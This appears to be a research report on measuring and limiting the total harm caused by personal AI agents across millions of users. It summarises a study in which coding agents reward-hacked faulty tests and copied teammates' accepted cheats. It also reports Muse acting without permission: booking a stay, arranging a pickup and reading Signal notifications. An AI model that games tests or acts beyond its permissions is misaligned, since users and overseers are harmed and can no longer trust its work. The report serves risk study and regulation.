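There seems to be no published study of how harmful events are distributed across the users of a personal agent. Jiang and Colditz's study comes closest, but their agents had no users. Without such a study, nobody can say whether the riskiest 1% of Muse or Dots users account for 5% of the harm or 80%.

A company could learn a good deal from one simple count: how many of its users have had more than one harmful event in a year. If everyone had the same risk and events were independent, repeat events would be very rare. In the first example, 10 million users had 119,000 events, an average of 0.0119 each. With equal risk, the expected number of users with two or more events would be:

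10,000,000 × (1 − e^(−0.0119) × (1 + 0.0119)) ≈ 700

In that example, however, 1% of users had 20 times the risk of everyone else. Applying the same formula to each group separately gives about 490 ordinary users and 1,750 high-risk users with two or more events, or about 2,240 in total. The company would see three times as many repeat cases as equal risk could explain. High-risk users would make up 78% of the people with repeat events but account for only 17% of all events, so the company could look for the reason among the people with repeat events.

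The count could mislead because one fault might harm the same person twice before the company fixed it, and because some people notice more mishaps than others. A company would need to exclude repeat events with a single cause, look for harm instead of waiting for complaints, and count victims as well as users.

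## Failures that reach many users at once or spread between agents

The calculations so far treat each user's mishaps as independent of everyone else's. This is reasonable for errors such as misreading one person's email, but not when a bad update harms thousands of people on the same day, agents copy bad behaviour from one another, or millions of valid requests arrive at the same office. In those cases, the sum of users' separate risks may be right on average but a poor guide to the harm in a bad year, or it may be wrong even on average.

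### The Muse messages

In November 2026, a Meta employee was using Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing when it told him he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse, and he feared it was showing him somebody else's balances. His post was one of more than two dozen reviewed by Reuters in which Meta staff described unwanted actions by Muse since its launch in September. Others had received messages about a childcare request they had not made, orders they had not placed and career advice they had not sought. Constantin's *An extreme privacy violation* (2026) reports that one employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another employee said Muse had offered to contact someone selling a coffee table, in a chat that was "not my conversation".

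Staff worried that Muse was mixing up accounts. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said instead that Meta had built in prompts to make Muse start conversations between sessions, and that the model seemed to be making things up in response. He added that it tended to invent messages about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations, which the company had already dealt with.

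Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to real people. In *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, a Fortune article based on the Reuters report, Ma (2026) described the messages as confirmed hallucinations but did not say who had confirmed this.

In another complaint, which was easier to check, an employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not remember giving it access to other apps. A colleague said he had found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters tried to reproduce this access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Muse read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone, and through the accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone.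 In Ma's later article, a Meta spokesperson replied that Android users must opt in before an app can read their notifications.

By November 24, Montana's attorney general was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). When Muse launched, a Meta executive told the Reuters journalist Katie Paul that it was impossible to rule out mistakes.

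The service is at fault in both explanations of the bank messages. If Muse mixed up accounts, the people whose balances appeared lost some of their privacy and probably never found out. If it invented the balances, no one's financial information leaked, but the same built-in prompts could have alarmed many other users. The posts cannot show how many people had either problem. Meta's employees have different versions of Muse from the public and also have a feedback group where they can complain.

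It is hard to say who the high-risk users are in a case like this. A study of the Signal problem might find that people with Android phones or Macs were at high risk and people with only iPhones were not. The Android owners would count as high-risk users under the definition used so far, but only because of how Muse's permissions worked on their phones. If the same thing had happened on every device, the study would have found no high-risk users. Meta's terms of service nevertheless hold users responsible for what their agents do.

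A single complaint may not reveal whether a failure affects other users. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Matt Robb used Meta's agent Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace in September. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or relied on an approval he had already given. Robb may have misunderstood what he was approving, but if Muse's wording misled him, it probably misled other sellers too.

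### The same average, but a much worse bad year

Suppose 10 million users each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful event in a year. They will average 1,000 events a year, with a standard deviation of about 32. In 95% of years, the total will be between about 938 and 1,062.

Suppose instead that the only danger is a faulty update, which has a 1% chance of happening each year and would harm 100,000 users chosen at random. The average is still 1,000 events a year, and each user's yearly risk is still 1 in 10,000.

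| | Independent mishaps | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Average events per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 9,950 |
| Events in a typical year | About 1,000 | 0 |
| Events in a 1-in-100 bad year | About 1,075 | 100,000 |

It takes very little correlation between users to produce this difference. If N users each have a probability p of an event, and r is the correlation between any two users' events, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is:

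Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

In the update example, r is only about 0.0099, too small for a researcher studying a few dozen users to notice. But with 10 million users, the second bracket is about 99,000, so the standard deviation is about 315 times what it would be if the mishaps were independent.

A company's own records are therefore a good guide to independent mishaps but a poor one to shared failures. After ten years of independent mishaps, it would have about 10,000 events and could estimate the rate to within about 2%. In the update example, there is a 90% chance that it would have recorded no events in that time, and it might conclude that its agent was perfectly safe.

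The two situations may not be equally bad, even though the averages match. A company can stop a shared failure with one repair, and it can often find and compensate everyone affected, while thousands of unrelated mishaps may each need a separate investigation. But if 100,000 people lose money or files in the same week, they will all need help at once from the same support staff and banks.

Other online services already fail in this way. In November 2026, an outage at Microsoft disrupted email around the world, and the company partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration also had failures. People in the US sent 6.4 million outage reports to the tracking site Downdetector in one week (Gioino, 2026, *The whole internet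 screams at once*). Downdetector's research chief thought the timing was partly coincidence and saw a falling trend overall, so that week is weak evidence that outages are becoming more common, but it does show how many people a few faults can reach.

An attributable fraction for a shared fault still makes sense as a long-run average. If an agent had both the independent mishaps and the risk of a faulty update, the update would account for half of the 2,000 events expected per year. But it would account for none of the events in most years and 99% of them in a bad one. Comparing users would also fail to reveal the fault's effect if everyone received the update together. If some people were still running the old version, their rate of mishaps would roughly match the rate everyone would have had without the fault.

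### Cheating that agents copy from one another

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in coding agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six leading models, using 20,111 agents (each counted once for every round it worked).

Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed, or by stopping and reporting the problem. It could also cheat, for example by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

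Most of the experiments used agents running GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of each member's code from the previous round, marked "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it had passed the tests. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

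The comparison within these teams could exaggerate the effect, because agents saw cheats only on problems where somebody had already cheated, and those problems may have been easy to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted accepted cheats in the file. A single planted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another study that Vaid cites, however, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this resistance may not extend to other settings or models.

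Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the tests had accepted a cheat. With the warning, cheating fell to 20% when the file did not say whether the cheat had passed, but 82% of agents still cheated when the file marked it as accepted.

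Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

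Imitation probably explains only part of that gap. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the 11% who cheated in the first round must have had some other reason. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those who saw an empty file. Cheating also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second one. The experiments with planted files are better evidence that agents copy cheats from one another.

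Vaid tested only programming tasks, and personal agents do not usually read one another's work. But they do exchange messages, and their users share instructions for them. If someone published a skill that obtained refunds by making false statements, good reviews might lead other agents to use it, much as the "accepted" label did in Vaid's teams. Nobody seems to have tested this.

When behaviour spreads between agents, multiplying the risk measured in a lone agent by the number of agents doesn't give the total risk. A rate of 7% would predict 70 cheats among 1,000 agents, but there would be 940 if all of them had seen an accepted cheat and behaved as Vaid's team members did. Comparing cheaters with their honest neighbours doesn't solve the problem, because the neighbours' risk depends on the cheaters. Comparing whole networks is safer. In Vaid's networks, 30% of agents were cheating after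 three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. The warnings therefore prevented about 60% of the cheating in that round, although this estimate comes from only a few networks.

### Malicious skills and superspreading

Malicious skills are a more immediate danger to OpenClaw users. The early audit counted 341 of them, but the harm depends on how many users installed each one. If 340 of them had ten users each and the last had 50,000, that one skill would account for 94% of the installations, and removing the other 340 would make little difference.

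Most of these skills would harm only the people who installed them. A skill could do more damage if it also made each agent recommend the skill to the owner's contacts. It would then spread like an infection, and a few people's agents might spread it much further than everyone else's.

Epidemiologists call this superspreading. In the 2003 SARS epidemic, for example, most patients infected few people or none, while a few infected dozens. Suppose that, in every 1,000 cases of some disease, ten people infect 40 others each and the remaining 990 infect 400 between them. The 1,000 cases lead to 800 more, or 0.8 new cases each. One case brought in from outside would eventually lead to this many cases in total, including itself:

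1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If the ten superspreaders infected nobody, each case would lead to 0.4 new cases on average, and an outbreak starting from one case would average 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 cases in total. The number of cases would fall by two-thirds, even though superspreaders make up only 1% of cases. The effect can be much larger when each case leads to almost one new case on average, because the chains of infection are very long.

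An attributable fraction based on people's own risk would leave out the infections that superspreaders pass to others. Superspreaders may be no more likely than anyone else to catch the disease, in which case the fraction attributed to being a superspreader would be zero.

If a popular OpenClaw setup guide recommended a malicious skill, its writer might lose one password and count as an ordinary user with one harmful event. Thousands of readers might lose their passwords too. A company looking for users with unusually many mishaps would miss the writer, even though correcting the guide could prevent most of the harm. To find the writer, the company would need to record where each user got the skill. There seem to be no published figures on how skills spread among OpenClaw users, so it is unclear how often this happens.

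### Valid requests that overload an institution

Some harm can occur even if every agent does what it should. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives the example of a government agency that receives a million coherent submissions that all follow the rules. Each one may be harmless, but the agency cannot read them all. Checking identities would keep out fake submissions but would not solve the problem. Officials might also misjudge public opinion, because a long, well-argued letter would no longer be a sign that someone cared enough to write it. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

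For example, suppose a refund office can process 10,000 claims a day and normally receives 9,000. If personal agents add 2,000 valid claims a day, the backlog grows by 1,000 claims a day, and after 100 days it amounts to ten days' work. Everyone has to wait, including people who have never used an agent.

None of the 2,000 extra claims is harmful by itself, so the per-user risks add up to zero. The extra claims also help people get money they were owed and might never have asked for.

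Dividing the blame between users does not work well here. Withdrawing one claim a day would hardly change the backlog, but withdrawing 1,000 would prevent it. If the extra claims came equally from Muse users and Dots users, removing either group's claims would prevent the backlog, so each group would have an attributable fraction of 100%. The fraction for all agent use is also 100%, but it is more useful because it compares the office with and without agents.

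### When one person's use changes another's risk

In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from air pollution research to describe such effects. "Personal exposure" is a person's own use of AI. "Ambient exposure" comes from AI in a person's surroundings, such as an insurer's use of it to decide claims, whether or not that person uses AI. In a US survey they cite, 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Many of the others would still have had some ambient exposure.

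Personal agents can expose more intimate details about non-users. Krištopaitytė (2026) warned in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse's memory could include details about its users' friends, relatives and contacts. Those people may never have agreed to this and cannot prevent it by changing their own settings.

One person's use of an agent can also prompt companies to make changes that affect everyone. JPMorgan Chase does not allow agents to act in customers' accounts, and Amazon does not let Muse shop on its site. Ma reported that the network upgrades needed to keep agents out might be contributing to outages. Nobody has established this link, but if it exists, people who have never used an agent could lose access to their bank because other people use agents.

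Epidemiologists call it interference when one person's exposure affects another person's outcome. The usual attributable fraction assumes no interference. Another difficulty, according to Parikh and colleagues, is that people who nominally use the same AI system may have quite different exposures, because the system adapts to each of them and changes with updates.

Interference can badly mislead a study, as an invented example shows. Every morning, 1,500 people try to book one of 1,000 medical appointments. Without agents, everyone has the same chance, and a third miss out. If 500 people get agents that book the moment the appointments become available, all 500 succeed. The other 1,000 people compete for the remaining 500 appointments, so half of them miss out.

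If everyone had an agent, 500 people would still miss out, because there would still be only 1,000 appointments. But a researcher who compared the two groups would find that nobody with an agent missed out, compared with 50% of those without one. Using the usual calculation, the researcher would attribute all 500 cases of missing out to not having an agent, which wrongly implies that giving everyone an agent would prevent them.

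Parikh and colleagues recommend methods that separate direct, indirect and total effects. In this example, the direct effect is that agent users' chance of missing out falls from 33% to zero. The indirect effect is that everyone else's chance rises from 33% to 50%. The total effect on the number of people who miss out is zero. A researcher could discover this by comparing whole towns where agents are common with similar towns where they are rare, but not by comparing neighbours within one town.

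## Setting a limit per user from a limit on total harm

Once a regulator has decided how much total harm it will tolerate, it can divide that total by the number of users or tasks to find the risk it can allow for each. It is harder to decide whether the total should be fixed, since a fixed total would require an agent to become safer for every user just because more people had started using it.

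### From a yearly total to a limit per task

Let T be the number of serious harmful events that a regulator will tolerate in a year, N the number of users, and n the average number of tasks per user per year. The limits are:

allowed per-user risk = T / N

allowed per-task risk = T / (N × n)

Suppose the regulator tolerates 1,000 serious events a year, such as emptied bank accounts or leaked medical records. If 10 million users each give their agent 1,000 tasks a year, the agents carry out 10 billion tasks a year. The allowed risk is then 1 in 10 million per task, or 1 in 10,000 per user per year. The table shows how the limits change with use if the total stays at 1,000.

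| Users | Tasks per user per year | Allowed per-user risk | Allowed per-task risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

With ten times as many users, the per-user and per-task limits both become ten times stricter. If the number of users stays the same but they give their agents more tasks, only the per-task limit becomes stricter.

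The 10 million users in this report's first example had 119,000 harmful events a year, most of them presumably minor. If one in 100 was serious, there would be 1,190 serious events a year, slightly over the limit. If the company then grew to 100 million users without improving its agent, there would be 11,900 serious events a year, and it would need to cut the risk per user by more than 90% to meet the limit.

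The company would also have to divide the per-task limit among the different ways an agent can fail. If it divided the limit equally among ten kinds of serious failure, each could happen at most once in 100 million tasks. Proving that an agent meets such a limit is a separate and difficult problem.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aircraft designers have long worked with numbers this small. They generally have to show that any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems has an average probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces this figure to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

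1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from hazards in the aircraft's systems, so a new aircraft should have fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft had at most 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic. Dividing the allowance equally among them gave each one a limit of 1 in a billion per hour.

The European regulator, EASA, gives the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and acknowledges that the number 100 was arbitrary. Without assuming some number, engineers could not have known whether an aircraft met the target until they had analysed all its systems together. If an aircraft had 300 such failures, each exactly at the limit, its total risk would be three times the target.

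This derivation starts from an accident rate, whereas the calculation for agents started from a number of events. The figure of 1 in a billion has not changed since Concorde, even though people now fly far more. If flight hours double, the same limit allows twice as many accidents. The FAA also warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

The FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" does depend on the size of the fleet. A failure meets it if nobody expects the failure to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. If a type flies 100 million hours in total, a failure with a 1-in-a-billion chance per hour has about a 10% chance of ever happening. Over a billion hours, the chance is 63%, which hardly fits the definition. The FAA therefore does not accept the 1-in-a-billion figure as sufficient evidence if experience indicates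 that the failure can occur.

Two other features of the aviation rules would suit agents. First, the limits are stricter for more severe failures. They are about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour for a "major" failure, 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" one that could kill a few people, and 1 in a billion for a catastrophe. A regulator of agents could likewise set separate limits on the total number of misfiled emails and of emptied bank accounts. Second, the rules require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. For an agent, this would mean that one misread message could never be enough to empty an account, because an independent check would have to fail too.

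### Cancer risks and the number of people exposed

American regulators of cancer-causing chemicals have had to decide whether a small risk to each person matters more when it affects many people. In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) reviewed 132 decisions by federal agencies. For each chemical, they looked for estimates of the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk and of the number of extra cancers in the whole exposed population.

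In the review's 58 cases with the necessary data, the exposed population ranged from 9,700 people to all 230 million Americans, but its size did not correlate strongly with the decision to regulate. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) later summarized the review as finding that population size played a role in the regulation of smaller risks, though the original finding was less direct. Travis and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they compared individual risk with the expected number of cancers.

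| Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | Few cancers expected in total | Whole US population exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | About 4 in 1,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1 million |

Between these levels, the decision depended mainly on cost. Agencies regulated a chemical if doing so would cost less than $2 million per life saved, although the cost data covered only 23 chemicals. In one case, the Environmental Protection Agency declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. It conceded that the risk to the people most exposed might have justified regulation by itself, but it expected less than one death a year in total.

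The agencies were stricter about risks that affected more people, but much less strict than a fixed limit on total harm would require. In a town of 10,000 people, a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 would cause one case. Among 230 million people, a lifetime risk of 1 in a million would cause 230. The larger population is 23,000 times the size of the smaller one, but the lowest individual risk that prompted action was only about 100 times lower.

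These figures describe what agencies did, mostly in the early 1980s, and do not prove that the agencies were right. The estimates were also deliberately high. For the sweetener saccharin, officials used a figure of 1,200 deaths a year while accepting that the true number could be zero. In almost a third of cases, agencies estimated the total by multiplying the most exposed person's risk by the number of people exposed. This method would badly overstate the harm from AI agents if it treated every user as reckless.

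### British limits for individuals and for large accidents

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets separate limits for the risk to one person and the risk of a large accident. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the highest tolerable annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards an annual risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice because most industries do much better.

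HSE proposed that an industrial site should have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. If such an accident killed exactly 50, a site at this limit would average one death per century. Most people would be far more alarmed by such a site than by one where a single worker died every hundred years, even though the average is the same.

A similar limit, on the probability of harming many users at once, would be useful for shared failures. The faulty update described earlier has a 1% yearly chance of harming 100,000 users, so it causes an average of 1,000 events a year. If those events were serious, the update would exactly meet the limit on the average total, and a regulator that wanted to rule it out would need the separate limit.

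HSE also recognized that many small risks can add up to an unacceptable total, but its enforcement policy was weaker. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of major chemical sites not to make companies reduce risks that were a concern only because of how many people they might affect. Companies could still make cheap improvements voluntarily. British practice is therefore a good model for using two limits, but it offers little experience of enforcing a limit on the total.

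### Benefits grow with the number of users too

If an agent saves each user 20 hours a year, 100 million users save ten times as much time as 10 million. It is not clear why both groups should have the same limit on total accidents.

Suppose a serious event costs $10,000 on average and each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having one in a given year. The company could halve this risk by adding approval requests, which would save the average user 50 cents a year in expected losses. If the requests took an hour of each user's time a year, few people would think them worthwhile. The number of users doesn't change this comparison, because the total time spent and the total losses avoided both grow in proportion to it.

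This objection to a fixed total is strong, but it applies only to safeguards whose cost grows with use. Suppose a company could instead halve the risk by spending $20 million a year on better monitoring, with no extra work for users. With 10 million users, the monitoring would prevent 500 events that together cause $5 million in harm. With 100 million users, it would prevent 5,000 events and $50 million in harm, so a cost-benefit rule would require it only of the larger company. Many safeguards have both fixed costs and costs that grow with use. For example, a program that checks an agent's actions costs money to develop and also uses computing power each time it runs.

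A cost-benefit rule would therefore tighten somewhat as a product gained users, until the company had adopted every safeguard worth its fixed cost. There is no reason to expect safety to improve tenfold with every tenfold increase in users.

The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends using cost-benefit analysis to help decide how much to spend on reducing risk, and finding out what worries the public and why. HSE objects that cost-benefit analysis alone sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. It therefore uses fixed limits for the highest risks and, below those limits, compares costs with benefits.

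Even then, HSE favours safety by requiring a company to adopt a reasonable measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The HSE guidance for chemical sites mentions a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of ten to one for risks near the upper limit. At that ratio, a saving of 50 cents per user could justify a safeguard costing up to $5 per user.

### Ten small companies and one large one

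Suppose 100 million people use agents, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious event in a year. If one company serves them all, it has 5,000 events and exceeds a limit of 1,000. If ten companies serve 10 million people each, every company has 500 events and meets the limit. The users are no safer, and a large company could also meet the limit just by splitting its agent into ten products.

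Aviation and industrial safety regulators face similar problems. The FAA wants no catastrophic failure to occur on any large aircraft covered by its standard, but it assesses each aircraft type separately. HSE applies its limit for large accidents to a single industrial activity. If ten independent sites each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident across all ten that year would be about 1 in 500.

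A regulator could avoid this by setting one total for the whole market and dividing it by the number of people who use any agent. With 100 million users and a total of 1,000 events, every company would have a per-user limit of 1 in 100,000. But a small company's limit would tighten whenever its rivals grew, and it would have fewer customers to share the cost of meeting it. The rule could therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

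The regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the per-user limit for several years, based on a forecast of how many people will use agents. If the forecast was too low, the total would exceed 1,000 for a while. Small companies would still have to meet the same standard as large ones, but they could plan for it.

### A separate limit for the worst-off users

Suppose an agent with 10 million users has 1,000 serious events in a year, an average risk of 1 in 10,000 per user. Half of those events could happen to just 100,000 users, perhaps people with failing memories. Their risk would be 1 in 200, compared with about 1 in 20,000 for everyone else, but the average would be the same as if all users faced equal risk.

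In Britain in the late 1990s, for example, the average risk of death from gas use was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks on their heating systems, which put their tenants at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity about annual checks, despite the low average.

The HSE guidance for chemical sites made this a formal test. Good practice was sufficient only if the risk to the whole population was broadly acceptable and no group or individual had a relatively high risk that the company could reasonably reduce. A rule for agents could combine a limit on the average with a limit of, say, 1 in 1,000 a year for any identifiable group. The second limit would have to apply to groups because nobody can measure one person's risk from events this rare.

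Heavy users complicate such a rule. Someone who gives an agent 50 tasks a day, each with a 1 in 10 million risk of a serious event, has about a 1 in 550 chance of one in a year. That risk exceeds the group limit even though every task meets the per-task limit. A limit per task seems fairer here, since the person also gets far more done than other users, but the limit per year makes more sense for people who are at risk because the agent works badly for them.

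People who never chose to use an agent may deserve the strictest limit. HSE tolerates a tenth as much risk for the public as for workers, and a user's friends have no more say over whether an agent can access their messages than neighbours have over a chemical plant. To apply a limit to people who aren't users, a company would have to count events by victim as well as by the user whose agent acted.

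### Limits for one answer and for a whole deployment

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safer kind of AI that would predict events without having goals of its own. A guardrail would estimate how much each answer raised the probability of a specified harm, such as the system's escape from human control, and would withhold the answer if the increase reached a threshold. A second threshold would apply to the combined effect of all the system's answers.

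Bengio and colleagues point out that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. They measure risk in log-odds, the logarithm of an event's odds. An increase of 0.01 in log-odds raises the odds by about 1%. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the total increase would be 10, which would multiply the odds by about 22,000. The probability of a one-in-a-million harm would rise to about 2%.

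Effects may not accumulate so simply, and Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying such a system would have to establish how the risk of one answer relates to the total. If that relationship were known and the deployment had a fixed length, the developer could divide the total allowance among the answers in advance. The developer could also track how much of the allowance remained and become stricter as it shrank. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work, and their safety argument depends on several assumptions that nobody has tested on a real system.

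The allowance in this proposal limits the probability of one specified event, while a limit on total harm from personal agents would count many separate mishaps. A running budget could still work for agents. A company that expected 1,000 serious events a year but had 700 by June could require more approvals for the rest of the year. A payment that an agent made without asking in March might then need approval in September. Users might reasonably object, since the payment would be no more dangerous than before.

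### Comparing agents with people who do the work themselves

Bengio and colleagues measure the risk of giving an answer against the risk of withholding it. They assume that withholding is the cautious choice and note that cases where it carries its own risk need a separate analysis. Personal errands are often such a case, because people who don't use an agent still send emails to the wrong person, miss payments and fall for fraud.

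Suppose 10 million people would make 3,000 serious mistakes a year if they did certain errands themselves, and an agent would make 2,000 on the same errands. The agent would exceed a limit of 1,000 serious mistakes a year, but banning it would lead to 1,000 more of them. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

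The comparison is only fair if it covers the same errands. People may ask an agent to do things they would never have done themselves, such as negotiating refunds or comparing 50 insurance policies, and any mishaps on those tasks add to the total harm. The benefits of the extra work should then count as well.

An agent that lowers total harm can also change who gets hurt. Some of the agent's 2,000 mistakes would affect careful people who would never have made such a mistake themselves, and the benefit to careless people may not console them. This is another reason to limit the risk that particular groups face, even when an agent reduces harm overall.

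A company that cannot serve everyone at first could make the comparison by giving access to a random half of its waiting list and then asking both halves about lost money, missed payments and misdirected messages. The trial would need to be very large to measure rare events, but could be smaller for more common mishaps. The company should ask everyone the same questions rather than rely on the agent's logs, which would reveal errors that people working alone might never notice.

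### How European law treats scale

European Union law already treats some digital services differently once they have many users. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated as "very large". It must then assess and reduce the systemic risks its service creates. An agent that runs errands may not be either, so it might not qualify however many users it had.

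The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk. A model can qualify because of its capabilities, which the Act presumes to be high if training used more than a set amount of computation. The European Commission can also designate a model based on criteria that include its number of registered users and its effect on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. These rules apply to the model, but much of an agent's risk depends on its permissions and the software around the model.

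Neither law sets a maximum amount of harm. The Digital Services Act adds its extra duties all at once at 45 million users, so a platform with 44 million users has none of them, and one with 450 million has much the same duties as one with 45 million. Under a fixed limit on total harm, the platform with 450 million users could cause only a tenth as much harm per user as the one with 45 million.

*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by the Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU rules focus on identifiable harm to individuals and neglect harm that builds up across a population. The Digital Services Act recognizes systemic risks, but the Board says the Act lacks enforceable thresholds for cumulative harm from lawful content. For example, a million recommendations that push people in the same direction may cause harm even if each one is harmless by itself.

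The Board is mainly concerned with how AI influences people's opinions and choices. The criticism applies less well to accidents caused by agents, because a deleted file or a mistaken payment has an identifiable victim. But a person who loses $40 is unlikely to sue, and an authority that receives a few complaints may not realize that a million other people have suffered the same loss.

Kommerskollegium does not propose new laws, and it acknowledges that cumulative harm is hard to define, prove and attribute. It also notes that different authorities supervise products and online services, and that none has overall responsibility for risks to society. To enforce a limit on the total harm from agents, an authority would need the power to collect incident data from every company and add it up.

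## Testing agents for harms that are rare per task

An agent can complete a 1,000-task benchmark without a harmful event and still be far too risky for 10 million people to use. In the earlier example, the regulator allowed one serious event in 10 million tasks. Ordinary tests are much too short to show that an agent meets a limit like that, and the alternatives all depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

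### The rule of three

If each run independently has a probability p of ending in a harmful event, the chance that n runs all end without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a harmful event, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety.

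The table applies the rule to 10 million users who each give their agent 1,000 tasks a year.

| Clean runs | Risk per task is below | Events per year could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |

To pass the 30-million-run test reliably, an agent has to be much safer than the limit. If its true risk were 1 in 20 million, half of what the regulator allows, it would have only a 22% chance of 30 million clean runs. At 1 in 100 million, the chance would be 74%. A company would also need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

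A test that finds no harm is weak evidence of safety if the testers didn't search thoroughly for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers searched before accepting that a treatment caused no adverse events. If an automatic checker catches only half of an agent's harmful actions, 30 million runs with no detected harm put the risk below 1 in 5 million per run, instead of the 1 in 10 million that a perfect checker would support.

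The runs must also resemble separate tasks from real users. Running 1,000 tasks 30,000 times each would produce 30 million runs but cover only 1,000 situations. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rewording a request without any hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

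Current agent benchmarks are much smaller than this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, with five runs of each. If an agent had broken no rules in its 130 customer service runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% on its violation rate. That bound would be too optimistic, because the runs repeat the same 26 tasks.

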